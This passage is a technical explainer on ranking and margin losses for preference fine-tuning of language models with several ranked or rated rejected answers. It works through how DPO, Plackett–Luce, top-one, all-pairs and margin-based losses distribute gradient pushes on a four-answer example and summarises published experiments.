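# Ranking losses with margins for preference learning from several rejected answers

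## Preference data with several rejected answers

Preference fine-tuning teaches a language model which of several possible answers to a prompt is best. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that it mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

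The usual training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and one rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Much preference data initially contains more information. A prompt may come with four or eight answers, each with a rank or a rating. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls such judgements list-wise feedback. One answer then counts as preferred and all the others as rejected, whether they are nearly as good or plainly wrong.

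Anyone who trains on such a list has to choose a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, and this choice determines how differently the rejected answers are treated. A ranking loss trains the model to put the answers in order, while a margin loss also sets how far apart their scores should be.

### Where the lists come from

Human annotators judge lists of answers partly to save reading time, since they need to read a long prompt only once to judge several answers to it. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) give this reason for the list format in *LiPO*. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. The OpenAssistant dataset has human ranks but no ratings. When Liu and colleagues kept only its English prompts with exactly three ranked answers, about 2,600 training prompts remained.

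Models now produce lists too. Sampling several answers to one prompt takes little compute, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) can sort them. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from a fine-tuned model and had an 11-billion-parameter reward model compare every pair. They labelled each answer with its average probability of winning, a number between 0 and 1. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the list length, but they are made only once, before training starts.

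According to Lambert, most popular open datasets now use a frontier model as the judge. UltraFeedback was the first of these, and Tülu 3 expanded its method. The data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 was built more simply, with the chosen answer taken from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. Because this data was created as pairs rather than ranked lists, there are no intermediate answers to recover.

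A ranking can also be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent annotators, near-ties, coarse rating formats and reward-model noise as sources of error that remain even when the prompt and its answers are fixed. Near-ties are especially awkward because the order of two about equally good answers is close to random, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether the annotator was certain or guessing.

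### What a single pair leaves out

According to Lambert, the most common practice is still to reduce ratings and rankings to one chosen and one rejected answer. A list of four answers contains six pairs, so the reduction discards five comparisons. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) treats the single pair as a special case of a list, in which the target distribution puts all its weight on one of the two answers. The quality of the other candidates then has no effect on the objective, even when several are about as good as the chosen answer.

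The distances between answers are also lost, even when the whole ranking is kept. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists of three answers, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The reward model's labels make the order nearly certain in the first list and show almost no difference between the answers in the second. A method that uses only the order treats the two lists identically.

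It is unclear how much the distances help. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of each preference in its reward model's loss, but the Llama 3 team removed it because, as Lambert reports, the improvement diminished with scale. This is one developer's experience with reward models and not a general result, but it is a reason not to assume that every discarded number was useful.

A prompt with $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers give 36 pairs and four give 6. Pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, and when the InstructGPT team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted. The team fixed this by putting all pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. Averaging also stops a nine-answer prompt from counting six times as much as a four-answer prompt.

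### Score, gap and push

Most of the losses for lists build on a loss for pairs, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That objective is to find a model $\pi$ whose answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ earn a high reward $r(x,y)$, while $\pi$ stays close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

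$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference of the two rewards enters. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels, and the intractable sum is gone. What is left of the reward is the score of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$:

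$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The gap is the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one, $g=s(y_w)-s(y_l)$. Maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences then amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset,

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(g)$$

A score measures how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the reference model does. The two models are the same at the start of training, so every score is zero. With $\beta=0.05$, the value that Liu and colleagues used, a score of 1.0 means that the log-probability of the whole answer has risen by 20. For an answer of 200 tokens, that is an average of 0.1 per token, or a rise of about ten per cent in each token's probability. Other methods use a different score, such as the plain log-probability or its average per token, but the algebra of gaps is the same.

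The push on an answer is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's score: a positive push raises the score and a negative one lowers it. For DPO it takes one line. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(g)$ is $-(1-\sigma(g))$, which equals $-\sigma(-g)$, and the gap rises with $s(y_w)$ and falls with $s(y_l)$. Hence

$$\text{push on } y_w=+\sigma(-g),\qquad \text{push on } y_l=-\sigma(-g)$$

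The push has size 0.5 when the two scores are equal. It approaches 1 when the model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one, and it shrinks towards zero, but never reaches it, as the preferred answer's lead grows. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting essential because a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

### Why the pushes sum to zero

In a pair the two pushes are equal and opposite. Something similar holds for a list of any length, provided the loss depends on the scores only through their differences. Add the same constant $c$ to every score. No difference changes, so neither does the loss:

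$$L(s_1+c,\dots,s_K+c)=L(s_1,\dots,s_K)$$

The derivative of the left side with respect to $c$ must therefore be zero. By the chain rule, that derivative is the sum of $\partial L/\partial s_i$ over all the answers, which is minus the sum of the pushes, so the pushes sum to zero. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, uses the same invariance to decide when two losses are equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues similarly prove that shifting the rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Their result also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings.

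When a loss depends only on the differences between scores, the total downward push on some answers equals the total upward push on others, and a designer can choose how to divide that push among the answers. Such a loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. If every score on a list fell by 5, the loss would be the same.

The balance applies to pushes on scores, but an optimiser changes the model's parameters, which all the answers share, so a positive push on an answer does not guarantee that its score goes up. The pushes also need not cancel when a loss depends on more than score differences. For example, Liu and colleagues tried a loss that penalises the squared distance between each score and its label, $(\psi_k-s_k)^2$. It came last of the seven losses they compared.

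### Ranking loss and margin loss

A ranking loss uses only the order of the answers, so replacing their ratings with others that keep the same order leaves the loss unchanged. DPO's loss has this property. It keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers widens, with no target size for the gap.

A margin loss has a target margin $m$, the gap $g$ it requires. The simplest version is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,m-g)$, which is positive when $g$ is less than $m$ and zero otherwise. The target may be the same for all pairs or depend on how much better one answer is than the other.

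Published names do not follow this division, and the paper most likely to mislead is an early one. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, introduced a method called SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration. They generated candidate texts with a fine-tuned model, measured how similar each candidate was to a reference text, and continued training on pairs of candidates. Write $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ for the log-probabilities of the more and the less similar candidate, $q_+$ and $q_-$ for the two similarities, and $m$ for a constant (the paper has $\beta$ in its place, unrelated to the $\beta$ of DPO). Their "rank loss" and "margin loss" are

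$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(0,\;m-(\ell_+-\ell_-)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max\big(0,\;m\,(q_+-q_-)-(\ell_+-\ell_-)\big)$$

Both are margin losses in the ordinary sense. The "rank loss" uses the same target margin however much the answers differ in quality. The "margin loss" scales the target margin with the difference in quality, so an eight-point difference requires eight times the margin of a one-point difference.

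On four summarisation datasets, with a model of about 500 million parameters, the "rank loss", which uses a constant margin, improved the overall ROUGE score (a measure of word overlap with a reference summary) by 4.27 per cent over fine-tuning alone. The "margin loss", which uses a quality-dependent margin, improved it by 3.63 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the relative order of the candidates matters more than the absolute values of their similarity to the reference. But both losses use a margin, so the experiment cannot show whether a margin is better than none. The difference between them is also small, and the "margin loss" did slightly better on one of the four datasets, drawn from Reddit posts.

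The word "margin" is ambiguous in another way. Gaikwad uses it for the gap, the current difference between two of the model's scores. Lambert uses it for the gap when he writes about DPO, but also for the target in the Llama 2 loss. "Training increased the margin" can therefore mean that the gap grew or that someone raised the target.

### Four answers to one prompt

In this invented example, a prompt has four answers, A to D, each with a rating out of 10 and a score under a model partway through training. A is the preferred answer, B is almost as good, C is mediocre and D is bad. The last column gives the DPO push on each rejected answer when it is paired with A.

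| Answer | Rating | Current score | Gap below A | DPO push in a pair with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.0 | – | – |
| B | 8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.50 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.31 |
| D | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −0.08 |

If training sums the losses from all three pairs, A gets an upward push of about 0.89, equal to the total downward push on the three rejected answers. Most of that downward push falls on B, the best rejected answer, which gets more than six times as much as D.

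There is a case for pushing B down more than C or D, as DPO does. The model currently scores B about as high as A, which makes B a hard rejected answer in the usual sense, whereas it already scores D far below A. The model therefore has the most to learn from the pair of A and B. However, B earned 8 out of 10, and most users would be content with it. Its one-point difference from A could easily be annotator noise of the kind that Wu and colleagues describe.

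C is ranked correctly, but its score is too close to A's. Its rating is exactly midway between those of A and D, while its score is 0.8 below A's and 1.7 above D's. Only a loss that uses the ratings can reflect this error.

The model already ranks D below A by a wide gap, so D arguably needs no further push, although it is the answer a developer would least like the model to give. Cutting this list to its best and worst answers would leave only the pair A and D. The push would be 0.08 in each direction, and B and C would receive none.

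## How a ranking loss acts on each rejected answer

Four ranking losses for lists differ in whether they compare only the preferred answer with the rejected ones or also compare the rejected answers with each other. They also differ in whether they compare answers in separate pairs or together in a softmax, which turns several scores into probabilities that sum to one. On the four-answer example, they divide the downward push on scores very differently among the rejected answers.

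The scores are again $s_A=1.0$, $s_B=1.0$, $s_C=0.2$ and $s_D=-1.5$, and the order is A, B, C, D. A push of size $u$ on an answer adds $u\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the parameter update direction. Changing the learning rate rescales all the pushes together, so their relative sizes matter more than their total.

### The preferred answer against each rejected answer separately

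The simplest approach forms one pair for each rejected answer $j$ and adds up the DPO losses:

$$L_{\text{sep}}=-\sum_{j\neq A}\log\sigma(s_A-s_j),\qquad \text{push on } j=-\sigma(s_j-s_A)$$

The example's pushes under this loss, now to three decimals, are +0.886 for A, −0.500 for B, −0.310 for C and −0.076 for D.

The push on a rejected answer here depends only on its own score and A's. Adding a fifth answer would increase the push on A and leave the pushes on B, C and D unchanged. When all scores are equal, the push on A is $(K-1)/2$ for a list of $K$ answers, so it grows with the length of the list.

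Adding up the losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities that A beats B, that A beats C and that A beats D. *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this product and states that the product assumes the comparisons are independent. Within a single ranking they can't be independent, because A takes part in all of them.

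### One choice from the whole list

The top-one loss replaces the separate comparisons with a single choice among all the answers:

$$L_{\text{top}}=-\log p_A,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Its gradient gives a push of $1-p_A$ on A and $-p_j$ on each rejected answer. The exponentials of the four scores are 2.718, 2.718, 1.221 and 0.223, which add up to 6.881. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.395, 0.395, 0.178 and 0.032, so the pushes are +0.605, −0.395, −0.178 and −0.032.

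*COS-DPO* (2024) traces the use of this probability as a training target to ListNet, a loss that search-engine researchers introduced in 2007. *STAIF* (2026) applies the top-one loss to instruction following, and *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to recommendation under the name S-DPO. Both papers derive the loss from the Plackett–Luce model by adding up the probabilities of every ranking that puts A first. Given that A is first, the probabilities of all possible orders of the other answers sum to one, so the total is $p_A$.

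To compare the two losses, write $x_j=e^{s_j-s_A}$ for each rejected answer. Then

$$L_{\text{sep}}=\log\prod_{j}(1+x_j),\qquad L_{\text{top}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j}x_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out the product gives $1+\sum x_j$ plus positive cross terms, so the separate-pairs loss is always larger when there are two or more rejected answers. In the example, it is 1.143 and the other loss is 0.929. Li and colleagues use this inequality to move from the first form to the second.

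The inequality also has a probabilistic explanation. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) consider three answers, A, B and C, with equal scores. The Plackett–Luce probability that A beats both B and C is 1/3, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives only 1/4. They explain the difference with a known construction of the model. Each answer has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, sooner on average if its score is higher, and the answers are ranked by the order in which their clocks ring. The product is smaller because it treats the two comparisons as independent, but if A rang before B, it probably rang early, and so probably before C too.

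Because $1-p_A$ can never reach 1, the total push under the top-one loss is bounded however long the list is. The rejected answers share it out. Chen and colleagues write the gradient in just this way, as an overall weight multiplied by a share for each rejected answer:

$$\text{share of } j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k\neq A}e^{s_k}}$$

The softmax loss puts 65 per cent of the push on B, 29 per cent on C and 5 per cent on D. This is more concentrated than with separate pairs, which put 56 per cent on B. B gets the most because the model currently scores it highest of the three. The formula doesn't use the annotators' ratings, so the pushes would be the same if they had given B a 1 and D an 8.

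Chen and colleagues count this concentration as an advantage because it directs training towards hard rejected answers. The argument suits their setting, where they draw rejected items at random from a catalogue and a wrongly high score is worth correcting. In a ranked list, however, a rejected answer with a high score may be a good answer, like B.

Separate pairs and the top-one loss can perform similarly in practice. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to summarise faithfully, using one correct summary and three corrupted ones per text. The faithfulness score was 0.74 with separate pairs and 0.73 with the top-one loss. They call the top-one loss "PL-DPO", although it contains only the first step of Plackett–Luce. They treated all three corrupted summaries as equally bad, so the experiment has no good rejected answer like B.

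### The full ranking

The full Plackett–Luce loss continues after the first choice. With A gone, it asks for the probability of choosing B from B, C and D, and then of choosing C from C and D. Number the answers by rank, so that answer 1 is the best and answer $K$ the worst:

$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log p^{(k)}_k,\qquad p^{(k)}_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

Here $p^{(k)}_i$ is the probability that answer $i$ wins choice $k$, when answers $k$ to $K$ are still available. Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss as the version of DPO for ranked lists. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the loss as $K-1$ classification problems, each with one correct class. *Follow the Winners* (2026) explains that the method PRO also eliminates answers rank by rank.

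The push on answer $i$ follows from the logarithm of a single choice, $s_k-\log\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $s_i$ has two parts. The first is +1 if answer $i$ is the one that should win this choice. The second is $-p^{(k)}_i$ if the answer is still available. An answer of rank $i$ is available for choices 1 to $i$ and should win the last of these, so

$$\text{push on answer } i=1-\sum_{k=1}^{i}p^{(k)}_i\quad(i<K)$$

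$$\text{push on answer } K=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}p^{(k)}_K$$

The worst answer has no positive term because it is never chosen and is the only one left after all the others have been. Yamashita and colleagues prove both formulas.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, from A, B, C, D | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.178 | 0.032 |
| Choice 2, from B, C, D | – | 0.653 | 0.293 | 0.054 |
| Choice 3, from C, D | – | – | 0.846 | 0.154 |
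| Sum | 0.395 | 1.048 | 1.316 | 0.240 |
| Push | +0.605 | −0.048 | −0.316 | −0.240 |

The top-one loss gives B a push of −0.395. In the second choice, B is the answer that should be preferred, so it gets a push of $1-0.653=+0.347$, which leaves a net push of −0.048. B therefore receives 8 per cent of the downward push, compared with 65 per cent under the top-one loss alone.

The push on A is the same as under the top-one loss because A appears only in the first choice. The later choices involve only rejected answers, and the pushes from these choices sum to zero, so they shift the downward push from B to C and D without changing the total.

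### When a middle-ranked answer rises

Yamashita and colleagues also state that an answer between the best and the worst gets an upward push exactly when its choice probabilities, summed from the first choice through the one it should win, total less than 1. The push is zero when the sum is 1 and downward when it is greater. The sum can exceed 1, as C's does, because it mixes probabilities from different choices. Yamashita and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that the model has already selected the answer.

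For the second-ranked answer the condition has a closed form. Write $R$ for the sum of the exponentials of the scores ranked below it, here $e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}=1.445$. Then B rises when

$$e^{s_B}<\sqrt{R\,(R+e^{s_A})}$$

which in the example means a score below about 0.90. B's score is 1.0, so it gets a slight push down. Had it been 0.8, the same loss would have pushed B up.

At the start of training, every score is zero, so each remaining answer is equally likely to be chosen at every step. The pushes on A, B, C and D are then +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The full Plackett–Luce loss therefore initially raises the second-best of four answers, whereas the top-one loss gives each of the three rejected answers a push of −0.25. In a list of eight, the best five answers are initially pushed up. In a long list, roughly the top 63 per cent are, because an answer is pushed up while the sum of its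 choice probabilities is below 1. For an answer a fraction $q$ of the way down the list, that sum is about $\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$, which reaches 1 at $q=1-1/e$.

In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose GraphDPO, which contrasts each answer with all the answers worse than it. For a strict ranking, its loss is the Plackett–Luce loss up to a constant factor. They expect the worst answer to get the strongest downward push because it appears in the most contrasts. This holds while the scores are close together, but in the example C gets −0.316 and D only −0.240, because the model already scores D so low that its probability in each choice is small.

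Their formula for the total push on an answer also needs a correction. It adds up the answer's probabilities in the contrasts that better answers should win, but omits the contrast that the answer itself should win. The formula is exact for D, which has no such contrast. For B, it gives a downward push of 0.395, as if B were never compared with C and D. Yamashita and colleagues include the missing term in their complete-ranking result.

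### The logistic loss over all pairs

The fourth loss uses DPO's pairwise term again, this time for all six pairs in the list:

$$L_{\text{all}}=-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

An answer gets an upward push from every pair in which it is the better one and a downward push from every pair in which it is the worse one. Collecting the terms gives

$$\text{push on answer } i=(K-i)-\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

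The first term is the number of answers ranked below answer $i$. The second is the number it would be expected to beat if the current scores were right. Elo updates in chess work the same way, changing a player's rating in proportion to the difference between actual and expected results. B ranks above two answers but has 2.114 expected wins under the current scores, so its push is −0.114. C ranks above one and has 1.466 expected wins, so its push is −0.466.

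| Loss | A | B | C | D | B's share of the downward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs with A | +0.886 | −0.500 | −0.310 | −0.076 | 56% |
| Top-one | +0.605 | −0.395 | −0.178 | −0.032 | 65% |
| Full Plackett–Luce | +0.605 | −0.048 | −0.316 | −0.240 | 8% |
| All pairs | +0.886 | −0.114 | −0.466 | −0.306 | 13% |

Comparing the rejected answers with each other matters far more here than the choice between pairs and softmax. It cuts B's share from more than half to about a tenth and gives the largest push to C, which the model scores too close to A for its rank. The all-pairs loss is also easy to modify because each pair can have its own weight, as in LiPO.

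The number of pairs is a problem only for very long lists. *DimPO* (2026), which ranks the tokens in a model's context instead of whole answers, rejects the all-pairs loss because of the computation and memory it requires. With nine answers or fewer, Liu, Sun and colleagues say that looping over all comparisons is negligible compared with running the model. The trainer has to compute each answer's score once and reuse it, because storing the 36 pairs from nine answers as separate examples would mean running the model on every answer eight times.

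### Lists with ties and missing comparisons

The last two losses need a complete order, and many lists don't have one. If a checker marks answers to a mathematics problem only as right or wrong, eight samples fall into two groups, and any strict ranking within a group is arbitrary. The Plackett–Luce loss treats this arbitrary ranking the same way as the real ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

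Liu, Sun and colleagues tested how much this harms accuracy, using models of four billion parameters and eight sampled answers per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PRO's strict ranking reached 88.8 per cent accuracy, and DPO with one pair from the same eight answers reached 87.1. On the harder MATH-500, PRO reached 82.3 and DPO 82.7. GraphDPO, which does not compare tied answers with each other, scored 92.4 on GSM8K and 87.4 on MATH-500 without added reference solutions.

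When answers are only right or wrong, GraphDPO reduces to a top-one loss for each correct answer against all the incorrect ones. So on these two benchmarks, the loss that ignored order among the rejected answers beat the full-ranking Plackett–Luce loss, probably because the rejected answers had no real order to learn. The results come from GraphDPO's developers and don't show how that loss would perform on lists ranked by people.

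Yamashita and colleagues handle missing comparisons within the Plackett–Luce model. They sample several answers to a prompt and run a set of tests on each. One answer beats another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, which is called Pareto dominance. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. A beats C, and B is comparable with neither.

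POLPO adds up the probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons and maximises the total. With three programs, three of the six possible rankings put the first program above the third, and their probabilities sum to $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_3})$. This is DPO's probability for that pair, and it doesn't depend on the second program's score. If we know only that one answer beats all the others, the sum is that answer's top-one probability. If we know the complete order, the sum is a single Plackett–Luce term.

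The push on an answer under POLPO is the average of its full-ranking pushes over the compatible rankings, weighted by each ranking's current probability under the model. If a trainer leaves the nearly tied A and B unordered and keeps both above C and C above D, two rankings remain, and they are equally probable because A and B have the same score. A and B then each get the average of +0.605 and −0.048, which is +0.278, so the loss no longer pushes them apart. C and D keep −0.316 and −0.240.

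Yamashita and colleagues trained models with three different losses on the same Pareto comparisons. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each trained model met every requirement. MBPP and APPS are programming benchmarks, IFM5 and MulDimIF test whether a model follows several instructions at once, and MathIF also requires a correct mathematical answer.

| Benchmark and model | All pairs | GraphDPO | POLPO |
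|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | 39.7 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| APPS Introductory, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 21.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| IFM5, Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| MathIF with thinking enabled, Qwen3-0.6B | 31.9 | 24.8 | 33.8 |

The all-pairs loss beats GraphDPO on three of the six results and trails it on the other three, mostly by less than two points. This fits the worked example, where the pairwise and softmax losses gave similar pushes once they also compared the rejected answers with each other. POLPO leads on all six, but by only 0.3 points on IFM5, and the APPS figures come from one training run per method.

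The same paper isolates the effect of invented order better with a variant that keeps POLPO's likelihood but ranks programs by the fraction of tests they pass. A program that passes two tests then always ranks above one that passes only a single, different test. On MBPP, this change lowered the result from 44.7 to 42.0 per cent with the smaller model, but by only half a point with the larger one.

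### What order alone cannot express

The four losses use only the order of the ratings, so each loss gives an answer the same push whether the four answers are rated 9, 8, 5 and 1 or 9, 3, 2 and 1.

The full Plackett–Luce loss suits the first list, where B is a good answer and the loss barely changes its score. In the second list, B is a poor answer that the model scores as high as the best one, yet it gets a push of only −0.048, while C, which is barely worse, gets more than six times as much. At the start of training, the loss would even push B's score up. The top-one loss suits the second list better, because no answer below A should rise, but it suits the first list worse. Choosing a ranking loss therefore means guessing how the ratings are typically spaced and applying that guess to every prompt.

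Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, explains the loss of information through a parallel with medical statistics. The Cox model estimates how patients' characteristics affect the time until an event, such as death. For each event, the model computes the probability that it happened to this patient rather than to another who was still at risk. A baseline rate common to all patients cancels from that probability, and the recorded times only determine who was still at risk, so doubling the gaps between events would not change the probabilities. Replacing patients with answers in the resulting formula gives the Plackett–Luce likelihood.

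The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks stays constant over time, and Nagpal argues that Plackett–Luce needs an equivalent assumption about the quality of answers. If some annotators love an answer on a polarising subject and others hate it, this assumption can fail, and a model fitted to the rankings is then likely to misjudge what people prefer. Nagpal suggests also estimating the baseline where absolute ratings exist, but he reports no experiment.

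ListNet can use the ratings by giving every answer a target probability $t_i$, which *COS-DPO* describes as a normalised version of the labels. The push on each answer is then $t_i-p_i$. Dividing each rating by the total gives B a target of 0.348 in the first list and 0.200 in the second, so its push is −0.047 in the first and −0.195 in the second, and the loss now distinguishes the two lists. But D's target in the first list is 0.043, slightly more than its current probability of 0.032, so the loss pushes D up even though it is the worst answer.

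## What a margin adds

In the four-answer example, A is rated 9 and C is rated 5, but A leads C by a gap of only 0.8. The pair is already in the right order, so DPO pushes the two answers apart with a force of 0.310. A margin loss compares the gap with a target margin $m$ and pushes harder while the gap is smaller than $m$.

### Hinge and logistic margins

Most margin losses have one of two shapes. For a gap $g$, with the push on the preferred answer at the right (the rejected answer gets the opposite):

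$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\,m-g),\qquad \text{push}=1\ \text{if } g<m,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

$$L_{\text{logistic}}=-\log\sigma(g-m),\qquad \text{push}=\sigma(m-g)$$

The hinge loss pushes at full strength until the gap $g$ reaches $m$, then stops. The logistic loss pushes less as the gap grows but never stops, and its push is still 0.5 at $g=m$. DPO uses the logistic loss with $m=0$. The table gives the push from the logistic loss for each of A's pairs, considered separately.

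| Pair | Gap | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.550 | 0.769 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.378 |

A logistic margin multiplies the ratio of $\text{push}$ to $1-\text{push}$ by $e^m$, which is about 7.4 for $m=2$. This matters most for pairs that the model already orders correctly. If a rejected answer leads by 3, a margin of 2 adds little, raising its push from 0.953 to 0.993. The margin also makes the pushes more equal. B's push is more than six times D's without a margin, and a little over twice D's at $m=2$. A hinge with $m=2$ would push B and C equally and not push D at all.

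*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a margin to support vector machines, classifiers that keep training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. If a model ranks two answers correctly but with only a small gap between them, a slightly different prompt may reverse their order. The paper also describes IPO, a relative of DPO, as fitting the gap to a fixed value. IPO's squared error narrows the gap when it exceeds that value, which neither of the losses above does.

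### A constant margin

The simplest choice is one margin for every pair. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, does this with a score that needs no reference model. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write it as

$$s(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad L=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-m\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Because SimPO also drops the reference model and averages over tokens, comparing it with DPO can't show what the margin contributes.

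Chittepu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping DPO's score and varying the margin. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds per method. In the table below, the first column of results is the share of test pairs with a positive gap. The second is the win rate against plain DPO according to UltraRM, a reward model that agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69 per cent of a sample. The last is the result on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, which compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

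| Margin | Test pairs correct (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 71.2 | – | 11.7 |
| Constant, 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Rating difference | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |
| Preference over preferences, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |

The constant margin gave modestly better results under UltraRM and no change on the other two measures. This is unsurprising, since a constant contains no information about the answers and the model can satisfy it by widening all the gaps between their scores.

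### Margins from ratings

A margin based on ratings does add information. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call their method ODPO and set

$$m=\alpha\,f\big(\text{rating}(y_w)-\text{rating}(y_l)\big)$$

with an increasing function $f$ and a constant $\alpha$ that controls the strength of the margin. Suppose $f$ leaves the difference unchanged and $\alpha=0.5$. In the example, the targets for B, C and D are then 0.5, 2 and 4, and the pushes are 0.622, 0.769 and 0.818. D was almost exempt under DPO and now gets the strongest push, while B, the nearly equal answer, gets the weakest.

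If we add independent Gumbel noise to both scores, the preferred answer still scores higher with probability $\sigma(g)$, which DPO maximises. It scores higher by more than $m$ with probability $\sigma(g-m)$, which ODPO maximises instead.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, using ratings from a sentiment classifier. They trained many models, plotted each one's average sentiment against its distance from the original model, and counted those on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other model beat on both measures. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 training pairs, ODPO models made up 100, 66 and 100 per cent of the front. On a second task, avoiding toxic text, the shares were 100, 100 and 57 per cent. These shares show how often ODPO was ahead but not by how much, and the classifier used to set the margins was also used to score the results. In a third experiment,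 on summarisation, the margins came from human ratings, and ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO against human-written summaries.

The margin in Llama 2's reward model worked similarly. Annotators marked one answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or said they were unsure), and stronger preferences got larger margins. According to Chittepu and colleagues, this improved the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose answers clearly differed.

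The Llama 3 team later dropped this margin, and Lambert reports that its gains were diminishing. One possible explanation is that a large dataset already reflects how far apart the answers in each pair are in quality. If annotators disagree about close pairs and agree about clear ones, a plain logistic loss learns small gaps for close pairs and large gaps for clear ones without using ratings. The smaller experiments fit this explanation, since Amini and colleagues found that ODPO's advantage was greatest when there were few preference pairs. However, none of these experiments approached the scale of Llama 3, and the explanation remains a guess.

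### Margins estimated during training

Ratings are often unreliable, because two annotators who agree on which answer is better may still give it different numbers. Chittepu and colleagues therefore replace the number with a comparison of comparisons. An annotator sees two preference pairs, possibly from different prompts, and decides which has the clearer winner. The model's current gap on the weaker pair becomes the target margin for the stronger one:

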